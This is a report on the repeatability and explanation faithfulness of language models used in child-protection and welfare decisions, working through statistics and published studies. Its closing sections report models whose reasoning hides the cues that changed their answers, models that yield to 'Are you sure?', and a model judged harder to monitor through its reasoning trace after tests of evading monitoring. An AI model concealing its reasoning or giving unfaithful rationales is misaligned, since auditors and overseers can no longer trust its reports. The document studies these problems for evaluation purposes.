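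Testing whether the mother's name affects the model's answer requires comparing rates over many runs. Suppose the model recommends a section 47 enquiry in 60% of runs on the nurse's report, whatever the mother is called. A tester who runs the report once as Claire and once as Amina will see different answers 48% of the time and may wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. If the model instead recommends an enquiry in 30 of 50 runs for Claire and 40 of 50 for Amina, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38. This is some evidence that the name has an effect in this referral, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

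Across many referrals, the tester needs both the average gap and the gap in each case. An average gap that favours one group is a bias. But a change of name might raise the chance of escalation in some referrals and lower it in others, which would leave the average close to zero even though the name affected what happened to individual families.

### How to count a change

"Flip rate" has several meanings. The table applies four measures to one imaginary model, which escalates a particular case in 90% of runs.

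| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that differ from the majority | 10% |
| Share of pairs of runs that disagree | 18% |
| Chance of at least one disagreement among 5 runs | 41% |
| Chance of at least one disagreement among 10 runs | 65% |

The second figure follows from the two ways in which a pair can disagree. Either the first run escalates and the second does not, with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or the reverse happens, with the same probability, and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. For an actual set of *n* runs with *k* escalations, the share of disagreeing pairs is

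2*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Nine escalations in ten runs give 20%. This is slightly more than 18% because the formula never pairs a run with itself.

Published studies use all these definitions. Yagubyan counts runs outside the majority, Ayyagari counts disagreeing pairs, and Rao and Callison-Burch count items whose verdict changed at least once in five passes. A supplier who advertises a "10% flip rate" could mean any of them. The pairwise figure is the most natural for a family, since it gives the chance that a second run would have led to a different decision.

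A small number of runs can also miss variation. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, the chance that 30 runs all give the usual answer is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A tester who sees no change in 30 runs can therefore say, with roughly 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 10%. When no run shows a change, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 unchanged runs on the same case. By the same rule, the four decision models that repeated all 50 of their decisions could still change up to about 6% of them.

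Pooling many cases gives a tighter limit on how often a model changes its decision, but only on average. If a model repeats its decision on each of 200 referrals, its average rate of change is probably below 1.5%. Its answers on one or two of those referrals could still be close to random.

### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose a council runs 200 invented referrals through a screening tool twice. The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of referrals that receive the same decision both times.

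| | Second run escalates | Second run does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run escalates | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First run does not | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The runs agree on 12 + 172 = 184 referrals, so raw agreement is high, at 92%. But the second run did not escalate 8 of the 20 referrals that the first run escalated. If one of those 8 families is in danger, whether anyone visits depends on which run the council used.

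Raw agreement is high because most referrals in the example are not escalated, and two runs will agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each run escalates 10% of referrals. If the tool picked them at random, both runs would escalate a given referral 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. The runs actually agreed 92% of the time, which is 10 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

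Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each decision is. Yagubyan compared the majority verdicts of the two OpenAI models and found raw agreement of 76% and a kappa of 0.51. That kappa is almost the same as in the council's example, although raw agreement is 16 points lower, because the verdicts were divided more evenly, which lowered chance agreement. If both runs close all 200 referrals, the formula gives 0 divided by 0 and kappa has no value. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safer, because anyone can work out both figures from it and also see the 8 dropped cases.

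Each run in the table escalates 20 referrals, so a manager who watched only the monthly count would not see that individual decisions had changed. Ayyagari found a real example of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge model, changed individual verdicts between reruns, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and every rerun put the same models in the top three and the top five. That would reassure someone ranking chatbots, but not a mother whose referral was escalated in one run and not in another, even if someone else's changed the other way.

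### Where the changes occur

In the studies of judge models, the changes are concentrated in a minority of cases. In Yagubyan's main experiment, two models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict on the question. The median question had a rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and around a third of questions produced the same verdict in all 50 runs. The average was higher because eight questions for each model exceeded 20%. The highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because the models could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict could account for fewer than half the runs.

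That experiment was a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality. Their order was also shuffled between runs, so some changes may reflect a preference for the first answer rather than random draws. At temperature zero, the average rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, although one question still had a rate of 50%. The two models' verdicts did not always vary on the same subjects. On the two ethics questions, one model never changed its verdict, while the other did so in 27% of runs. A list of difficult cases drawn up for one model may therefore miss cases that are difficult for its successor.

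Ayyagari's much larger study shows a similar pattern at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten reruns on 87.5% of 5,000 comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The overall disagreement rate is therefore 5%, but hardly any individual comparisons have a rate near that average. The other three judge models had similar disagreement rates on the comparisons where their verdicts varied, and differed mainly in how many such comparisons there were.

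These cases are close calls, which is easiest to see in a system that reports its probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on whether students' chemistry answers met particular marking criteria. A probability of at least 50% counted as "met". Over five passes, between 2.9% and 3.3% of the verdicts changed at least once, depending on the form of the question. Every change occurred where the average probability was between 40% and 60%. The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts. Even with the steadiest form of the question, only 36% of them were identical in all five passes. Most of these changes did not affect the verdict because the probability was far from the cut-off.

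A general-purpose model in the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna, was less consistent. It gave the same verdict both times on 71 of the 82 items it judged twice (87%). Its supplier fixes the temperature at 1, so customers cannot lower it.

Marking chemistry is very different from child protection, so findings about safeguarding have to come from tests on safeguarding cases. But the arithmetic behind the pattern is the same for any subject. When two answers have similar probabilities, a small disturbance or a random draw can change which one the model gives, whereas if one answer has nearly all the probability, small disturbances don't change the result and random draws seldom do.

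### Why the test needs borderline cases

A supplier can therefore obtain almost any average flip rate by choosing which cases to test. Suppose a model never changes its decision on clear referrals but decides borderline ones as if by coin toss, so that two runs on the same borderline case disagree half the time. A test set of 190 clear referrals and 10 borderline ones gives an average flip rate of 2.5%. With 100 of each, the same model's rate is 25%, and with no borderline cases it is zero.

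The remedy is to report separate rates for clear and borderline cases, then weight each rate by how often that kind of case occurs in the council's own work. If 15% of the council's referrals are borderline, this model's combined rate is 7.5%. The separate rates are more useful than the combined one because a supervisor is most likely to want a second opinion on borderline referrals, where a confident but arbitrary answer could also sway her most.

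A tester can find borderline referrals by having several experienced practitioners judge each referral independently and keeping those on which they split, as practitioners did over the six-year-old girl in the Basque study. The tester can also write pairs of referrals that differ in one important fact, so that one falls just below a threshold and the other just above. Both methods find cases that are borderline for people, but the model's borderline cases may be different. The tester can find some of those only by running the model, including on referrals that every practitioner considers obvious.

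As a shortcut, Fu and colleagues suggest reading the token probabilities from a single run and looking for those in the middle range. This should work well for a one-word answer, but it's less reliable when the model explains itself first, because the explanation may make one verdict almost certain before the model states it. In the earlier example, the recommendation depended heavily on which of the two opening sentences the model produced. A tester who checked only the probability of the last word could find 99% in every run, even if the verdict changed between runs.

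The test should also include clear cases, because a single changed answer on one of them can be enough to reject a tool. If a model recommended an enquiry about a baby with unexplained fractures in 29 runs out of 30, the one exception would barely raise the average flip rate of a large test set, but no council should accept it.

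## How consistent are current models on safeguarding cases?

Language models repeat their answers most reliably when they only have to find something in a record, such as a mention of alcohol. Much of the research on harder questions, such as whether a father is cooperating or how much danger a teenager is in, compares a model's answers with people's but never runs the same case twice. These comparisons can show how often a model is right, but a council also needs to know whether it would get the same answer if it ran the case again.

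### Finding facts in case records

Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, ran about 15,000 child protection records through the same model twice. The records were investigation summaries from a state in the American Midwest. The model was gpt-oss:20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which is small enough to run on an agency's own computers. The prompt was identical both times and the temperature was low, at 0.2. The model first decided whether a summary described a substance-related problem. If so, it marked each of seven types of substance as present or absent. (The types come from DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.)

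On the first question, the two runs matched on 99.1% of records, with 136 of 15,339 changing. The published agreement by substance is 97.1% for alcohol and for cannabis, 95.1% for opioids, and 92.1% for stimulants such as cocaine and methamphetamine. These four percentages seem to count the 136 changed records as disagreements about every substance, and would be one to two points higher without those records. The abstract gives a range for all seven substance types, but the results table leaves out sedatives, hallucinogens and inhalants.

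Raw agreement overstates consistency here, because most records don't mention opioids or stimulants. The counts are more informative when limited to records where at least one run found the substance.

| Substance | Both runs found it | Only one run found it | Share found by only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 2,272 | 89 | 4% |
| Cannabis | 4,258 | 91 | 2% |
| Opioids | 1,385 | 250 | 15% |
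| Stimulants | 1,647 | 484 | 23% |

Kappa for stimulants comes to about 0.83, which is high by the usual standards. That could be enough for estimating how many families in the state are affected by methamphetamine, but it might not be enough for a social worker searching one family's file, because nearly a quarter of the records with a stimulant in one run had none in the other.

Most disagreements between the two runs about stimulants were probably mentions that one run had missed. A human reviewer checked 100 records that the model had marked as positive for stimulants and found 99 correct. Each run marked about 1,890 records on average, so if that sample was typical, around 19 were false alarms. But about 242 of each run's positives were not marked positive in the other. Even if all 19 false alarms were among those 242, more than 200 would be real mentions that the other run had missed.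 The repeat run exposed these misses, but the human check could not have, because it covered only records the model had already flagged. Perron and colleagues did not separately measure how often the model overlooks each substance.

The model did much worse on two rare drug types. Only 56% of its hallucinogen labels and 35% of its inhalant labels were correct. It labelled one file as involving inhalants because of tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", although the drugs were cocaine and heroin.

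A correct label can also mislead. The prompt's instructions were to mark opioids as present even if the record mentioned them only as treatment, such as at a methadone clinic. A mother who has been stable on methadone for years therefore gets the same label as a parent who injects heroin. That may suit a researcher counting families, but a supervisor could easily read the label as current drug use.

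Models answer some questions of fact more accurately than others. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, tested models on four sets of 500 child welfare records from Michigan. Each set was used to test for one factor, which was present in half the records. Their preferred model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which wrote out reasoning before answering. Its kappa against the reference labels was 0.96 for opioids but 0.74 for domestic violence. Because half the records were positive, chance agreement is 50%, so these kappas mean the model was wrong on about 10 of the 500 opioid records and about 65 of the 500 domestic violence records.

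Case files usually mention opioids by name but often don't name violence between partners. Qi and colleagues point out that a note about "mother's boyfriend" may indicate a danger or a source of protection. The comparison is imperfect because the opioid labels came from a dictionary of drug terms, while the domestic violence labels came from trained social work students, who did not always agree with one another.

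Qi and colleagues also describe the models' outputs as highly consistent at a temperature of 0.2, but they report no figures from repeat runs. Elsewhere, they attribute a gap between two settings of the largest model to random variation. By their count, the gap was 15 of 500 records, or 3%.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

Whether a parent cooperates with social workers is usually a matter of judgment. For example, a mother may miss three appointments in spring but attend every one after her partner moves out in June. Whoever reads the file has to decide whether she cooperated over the year as a whole.

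Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 on this question. They used reports from the Swiss canton of Zurich, where social workers write one roughly every two years for each child they support. Two child protection experts read 100 reports, judged the mother and father separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. The largest model matched their verdicts 89% of the time, the middle one 84% and the smallest 80%.

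The largest model did better on mothers (93%) than on fathers (85%). With 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The smallest model did slightly better on fathers. But the two experts also agreed less about fathers before they conferred. Stoll and colleagues suspect that the files cause the difference, because social workers tend to meet mothers earlier and more often and to write about them in more detail. When a file says little about the father, even a good model has little evidence about him.

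The 89% accuracy also depends on how the answers were grouped. The model could answer that a parent cooperated, that the parent did not, or that the report contained no evidence. The experts found it hard to separate the first answer from the last, so the researchers merged them. With all three kept apart, accuracy was 78%. Merging them is sensible for finding documented problems, but in an individual case it groups a father nobody has contacted with fathers who came to every meeting.

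The published methods describe no second run, so repeatability is unknown, but accuracy sets a limit on it. When a question has two possible answers and two runs disagree, one of them must be wrong. If each run is wrong on 11% of verdicts, the two can disagree on at most 22%. They could also make exactly the same mistakes and never disagree, so the true figure for the Zurich reports could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. The temperature was 0.6, higher than in the American tests, and the model could write up to about 6,000 words per report, most of it reasoning, so two runs had many chances to diverge.

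Instability would matter more in the next step, because random errors would accumulate against families with many reports. Stoll and colleagues ran the largest model on all 29,770 reports and flagged a case if any of its reports showed a lack of cooperation. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of reports at random, a case with one report would have a 5% chance of a false flag, but a case with five reports would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵).

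### Predicting what happens next

*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 real English referrals, and is perhaps the closest thing to a test of screening. It used version 3.5, which already looked dated when the paper appeared. Wilkins and Benett asked ChatGPT, for instance, how likely the council was to close the referral and whether the child would come into care within six months.

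ChatGPT's average Brier score was 0.42 and the social workers' was 0.49, where lower is better. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.065). This version of the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Some questions had four options and so were harder, but neither score suggests much skill at forecasting.

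In one referral, which is close to the invented case, a community mental health nurse reported that an 11-year-old boy, Aadesh, lived with an uncle who used heroin and was violent towards the boy's mother. ChatGPT scored 0.31 on the questions about him. The social workers averaged 0.38, but individuals ranged from 0.05 to 0.85. Wilkins and Benett asked ChatGPT each question only once, so their results don't show how much its score on this referral would vary.

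They list this as a limitation and say that a better test would repeat each question and average the answers. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have done well partly because it is less prone to noise than people are. That is plausible, since a model doesn't get tired as it works through referrals, but only repeated runs could show it.

### Deciding who comes first

Some safeguarding decisions are about priority, such as when an agency with ten places and fifty families must decide which families are worst off. Homelessness services in St Louis face this problem, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues used the services' records in *Street-Level AI* (2025) to see how models would solve it.

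The researchers used questionnaire answers about health, housing and safety from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get the more intensive help. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they drew 40% of the pairs at random (about 97,000 for the families) and calculated a complete ranking from the results. They did all this twice with each of two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

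The two rankings from the same model had little in common, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Group | Llama, first ranking against second | DeepSeek, first ranking against second |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If the scores behind the rankings follow a bell curve, Llama's correlation of 0.13 means that a family in the top tenth of its first list would have about a 15% chance of being in the top tenth of its second. Choosing families at random would give a 10% chance. Even at 0.48, the best result in the table, the chance would be only about a third.

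Some of the difference may come from the method, since each ranking used its own random selection of pairs. But each family appeared in about 280 comparisons per ranking, and a model that consistently judged who was worse off should have produced fairly similar rankings from that many. A second model also extracted the choices from DeepSeek's long answers, which may have added errors.

A separate test in the same paper gave a much more reassuring result. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households with only a few facts about each household, such as income, disability and number of children. They ran every pair ten times, and a model mostly made the same choice each time it was given the same pair.

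The tasks differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the results. The second test used mostly bigger models, far shorter descriptions and ten pairs, whereas a ranking of 698 families contains thousands of near-ties. Its stable result is therefore not evidence for a tool that has to sort a council's whole waiting list.

The models answered each pair consistently but did not all follow the same policy. In one version of the test, they saw only predictions of how likely each household was to become homeless again. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven models favoured the one at lower risk. Both policies have defenders, and people who took an earlier version of the test were also split between them. But an agency that replaced one model with another could reverse its priorities without anyone deciding to, and repeating the test on either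 model would not reveal the change.

### Deciding who qualifies for support

The most recent models in this group of studies made decisions about disability. In Poland, a local board decides whether a disabled person is unable to live independently and so needs constant or long-term care. The board's decision can determine whether a parent can afford to give up work to provide that care.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, put the boards' question to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 35 physicians and psychologists. The cases were fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, each written in two versions. In some pairs, one version put the person's difficulties first and the other spread them through the text. In others,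 the person looked upset in one version's photograph and calm or happy in the other's.

Neither change had a significant effect on the models or the experts. The result is mildly encouraging, and there is little other evidence on invariance in welfare decisions from 2026 models. But the sample was small, and Wodziński and colleagues say the changes may have been too subtle. They also compared only averages, which can hide changes in individual cases.

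Each model answered every version three times at its default temperature. The researchers chose that setting because they reasoned that a model with consistent opinions should give the same answer despite some randomness. They did not report how often an answer changed, although they had the data to calculate this for current models and it would have been more useful than much of what they did report.

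The "decision inconsistency" in the title refers instead to an apparent mismatch between participants' decisions about support and their ratings of how well each person functioned, from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good). The researchers found no significant link between lower ratings and more frequent support, among models or experts. They seem to have compared each participant's totals rather than individual cases, so the result can't show that a model refused support to the people it rated as most impaired. The two answers can also reasonably differ, since a boy with severe dyslexia may be impaired at school and still wash, dress and travel on his own.

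The disagreement between the professions is more convincing. Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but physicians granted support in an average of 3.7 of ten cases and psychologists in 5.4. Most physicians took the law's phrase "basic life needs" to mean eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The models granted support about as often as the physicians did and mostly defined the phrase the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned communication in its definition but did not grant support more often as a result.

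All seven models might therefore repeatedly refuse an autistic girl who can dress herself but can't tell a stranger she is lost.

### Suicide risk and repeated mistakes

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested repeatability far more thoroughly than the other studies. It used 100 conversations with girls and women aged 14 or over from krisenchat, a German crisis service where young people write to counsellors. Four counsellors rated each conversation on a checklist of 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The total score places a person at low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the sample had 25 conversations at each level.

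The model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from late 2023. It answered every item 30 times at each of three temperatures and with each of three prompts. One prompt contained only the question, another added examples, and the third included an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the results at temperature zero. Repeatability is reported as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement.

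| Prompt | Repeatability on "very high" | Very-high-risk cases found | High-risk cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | 6% | 5% |
| With examples | 0.97 | 31% | 48% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.95 | 30% | 23% |

When the prompt contained only the question, the model was perfectly repeatable but missed nearly everyone in serious danger. It was repeatable because it hardly ever used the top two categories, much as a filter that closes every referral is repeatable. Some of the misses were only one level too low, but many were further off, since the model also rated about half of the young people above low risk as low risk.

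The figures in the last two columns also come from a majority vote over 30 runs, which a service that ran the model once per conversation would not have. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding examples to it raised the share of high-risk cases found from 5% to 48%, with the same model, conversations and temperature.

Raising the temperature to 1 made the answers much less repeatable, especially in the middle of the scale. With step-by-step reasoning, alpha fell from 0.98 to 0.27 for moderate risk, but only from 0.95 to 0.69 for very high risk. The counsellors also agreed more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. One would expect this pattern if answers change mainly in borderline cases.

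The same model answered all 16 items about the same people, so comparing its results across items is a fairer way to compare fact-finding with judgement than comparing studies of different models. The model agreed closely with the counsellors on whether someone heard voices, but poorly on hopelessness, which a reader usually has to infer. The counsellors agreed with one another almost perfectly on social withdrawal, so that question does have an answer, but the model did little better than chance on it.

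But concrete questions did not always produce reliable answers. With the question-only prompt, the model found just 4% of the suicide plans. In one step-by-step answer, it wrote that the person had confirmed a plan, then concluded that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

### Partner violence and what people disclose

Newer and larger models have done better on tidier material. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidal feelings or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. They turned each account into a short case description and gave it to 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models identified the type of risk correctly in every case. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own in 84% of cases, and Claude's did in 81%. Agreement was highest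 for partner violence and lowest for suicide and self-harm.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because every description openly stated one main type of risk, and GPT-4 had helped to polish the text. The nurse's report, for example, mentions violence, heroin and three children. When 111 of the participants later rated the descriptions of their own lives for accuracy, the average was 3.2 out of 5, so the models may have been rating accounts that differed somewhat from what people had experienced.

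A person's own rating is also a debatable standard for violence. One description concerns Louise, whose partner hits her, takes her wages and pressures her into sex. She does not believe her life is in danger, but a model that disagreed might be right. The reported kappas, 0.87 and 0.84, presumably give partial credit for near misses, because they are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for an ordinary Cohen's kappa.

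Vowels and colleagues do not report any repeat runs in this comparison. They cite earlier research in which Amanda, a therapy chatbot, identified risk in only a minority of the conversations where a human reader saw it. That finding seems a better guide than the comparison to what would happen if the nine-year-old typed a message about her mother's partner, because she would not supply a case history and might write only that she doesn't like it when he comes home.

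### The missing test

The table shows how little researchers have measured about repeated judgements. "One" in the last column means the paper reports a single run or doesn't mention repeats.

| Study | Models | Cases | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perron and colleagues | gpt-oss:20b (2025) | About 15,000 US child protection records | Two |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3 and gpt-oss:20b (2025) | 2,000 US child protection records | One |
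| Stoll and colleagues | Qwen3 (2025) | 100 Swiss child protection reports | One |
| Wilkins and Benett | ChatGPT 3.5 | 12 English referrals | One |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Two small models (2024) | 1,584 US homelessness assessments | Two rankings |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-4 | 10 pairs of households | Ten |
| Wodziński and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-5.5 | 10 Polish disability cases in two versions | Three, changes not reported |
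| Thomas and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 100 German crisis chats | 30 per setting |
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 180 case descriptions | One |

The only repeat test on child protection files was about identifying the substances mentioned in them. The repeat tests of judgement used other kinds of cases and mostly older or smaller models. None of these studies ran a child protection referral many times through a model from 2026 and counted how often the decision changed, so they give no flip rate for GPT-5.5 on the nurse's report. Companies have since released newer models.

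Evidence from other tasks supports guesses in either direction about how consistent current models are on safeguarding cases. Larger models have tended to repeat their answers more reliably on general-knowledge questions, which is a reason for optimism. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, changed its verdict on 13% of the chemistry items that Rao and Callison-Burch ran twice. Marking chemistry answers against fixed criteria ought to be easier than judging significant harm.

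None of the studies reworded a referral while keeping its facts, or changed only a family's name or ethnicity. The evidence on how such changes affect a model's output is general and comes from other fields. Pokharel and colleagues cite medical research in which small changes to the input drastically altered a model's recommendations about risk. A council would have to test whether recent models respond differently when a mother is called Amina instead of Claire.

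The test would not be expensive. The largest model in the Zurich study took about 45 seconds per report on one powerful server. At that speed, running 100 referrals 30 times each would take about 38 hours, and most referrals are much shorter than a five-page report.

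## Do a model's stated reasons show why it decided?

Running a case many times shows how often a model's decision changes, but not what the decision depends on. Current models readily give reasons when asked, but those reasons may have had little to do with the decision.

Suppose a social worker is assessing the invented family, and by Wednesday evening the file has six entries.

| Entry | Source | What it records |
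|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, hospital nurse | The mother has a cut above her eye and says her partner threw a glass. Three children were at home |
| 2 | Monday, hospital nurse | Both adults show signs of heroin use |
| 3 | Tuesday, mother by phone | Her partner has moved out and won't be back |
| 4 | Tuesday, health visitor | The baby is well and gaining weight |
| 5 | Wednesday, teacher | The boy of six said the partner slept at the house last night |
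| 6 | Wednesday, ward manager | She doesn't think this is a family for social services |

The social worker asks a language model to rate the risk to the children as medium or high. It answers, "Medium. The partner has moved out, the baby is well, and the mother has agreed to drug treatment." This rationale is plausible, and a busy reviewer could easily accept it. But when the social worker deletes entry 6, which gives the ward manager's opinion, and runs the file again several times, most of the ratings are high. The original rating depended on that opinion, which the rationale doesn't mention.

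### Causes, justifications and pointers

An explanation of this rating could describe its causes, such as the ward manager's opinion, which helped make the answer medium instead of high. The explanation could also be a justification, which gives reasons that a reviewer can assess. The reviewer can ask whether the partner has moved out, and whether that would be enough for a medium rating, without knowing what led the model to give one. Or the explanation could direct the reviewer to evidence ("see entry 3").

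A judge deciding about these three children mostly needs the justification and the evidence. An auditor also needs to know what caused the model's decision, because a tool that follows the most recent caller's opinion will make mistakes on other families' files too. The auditor can't assume that the model's rationale identifies those causes. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale may help communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but argues that its plausibility doesn't show what produced the decision.

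Pointers are the easiest of the three to check, but a model may point to the wrong entries, as Moon and colleagues found with case notes at the Canadian agency.

### What it means for a rationale to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what affected the answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of unfaithful explanation in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. An incomplete explanation omits something that affected the answer, such as the ward manager's opinion, and an unsound one cites something that had no effect.

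In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed or removed one fact in a question at a time and ran each version 50 times. They compared how much each change affected the answers with how often the explanations cited that fact. One medical question concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. Almost all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. The models date from 2024 and the researchers used only 30 questions per task, so the study is better evidence that explanations can misrepresent what influenced an answer than of how often they do so now.

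A model's stated doubts can be misleading too. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell because the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, the description was still ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model cautious about social groups. If a model declines to rate a family because of "insufficient information", it might be reacting to a mention of the family's religion. A social worker who looked for the missing information would then be wasting her time.

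### Planting a cue

Testing every fact in a file takes many runs. A quicker method is to add a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked it again with a cue added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, a second model judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. The cues usually changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, whereas random variation and small differences in wording changed about 1% to 5%.

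The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a cue that had changed the answer.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
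| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better on most cues, and Chua and Evans tentatively suggest that training may explain the difference. Developers often train ordinary models with a scoring system that marks the whole response, including the reasoning, while DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. When they used GPT-4o as such a scoring system, it gave higher marks to responses that left the cue out.

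Exam questions with planted hints are artificial, as Chua and Evans acknowledge, but the situation in the last row of the table will also arise in real offices. A supervisor who doubts a rating might type "Are you sure?", and the model may change its answer and support the new one with facts from the file. An auditor who saw only the final rating and its reasons would have no sign that the model had changed its answer because the supervisor questioned it.

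### Newer models and their developers

More recent reasoning models acknowledge hints more often in some tests, though far from always. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to a judge model, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

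How often influential hints were acknowledged in the traces also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% for those that gave a professor's opinion, and 36% for those indicating that the model had chosen the same answer before. Case files are full of colleagues' opinions and earlier ratings, which are more like the second and third kinds of hint.

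Final answers, which are what a user normally reads, mentioned the hint much less often than traces did. A keyword search found it in about 88% of traces and 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model that Perron and colleagues ran on child protection records, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search cannot show whether the model relied on the hint, but one argument for storing traces is that an auditor with only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have found no mention of the hint to investigate.

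The rates also depend on the method used to measure them. When Young used a second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three judge models, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68% to 99%. A supplier's claim that its traces are "95% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also explains how it measured faithfulness.

Two smaller models did much worse with a more casual cue, in which the user mentioned liking one of the options. Luo and colleagues found that when the cue changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it in about 22% of cases and Gemma-4-12B in 12%, after an adjustment for chance. When the models were told to ignore the user's opinion but it still changed an answer, their explanations almost never mentioned it. A council that adds such an instruction to its prompt may therefore find it harder to spot the cases where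 the user's opinion still changes the answer.

Developers rely on traces to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading them can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra would conceal why it rated a family as medium risk. OpenAI still concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the trace.

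Some of Astra's reasoning may not be readable. Fortune (2026) reports that, because of a change in the model's design, part of its reasoning isn't expressed in natural language. OpenAI researchers say that coverage of the change caused undue alarm and that the company limited how far the new design was used.

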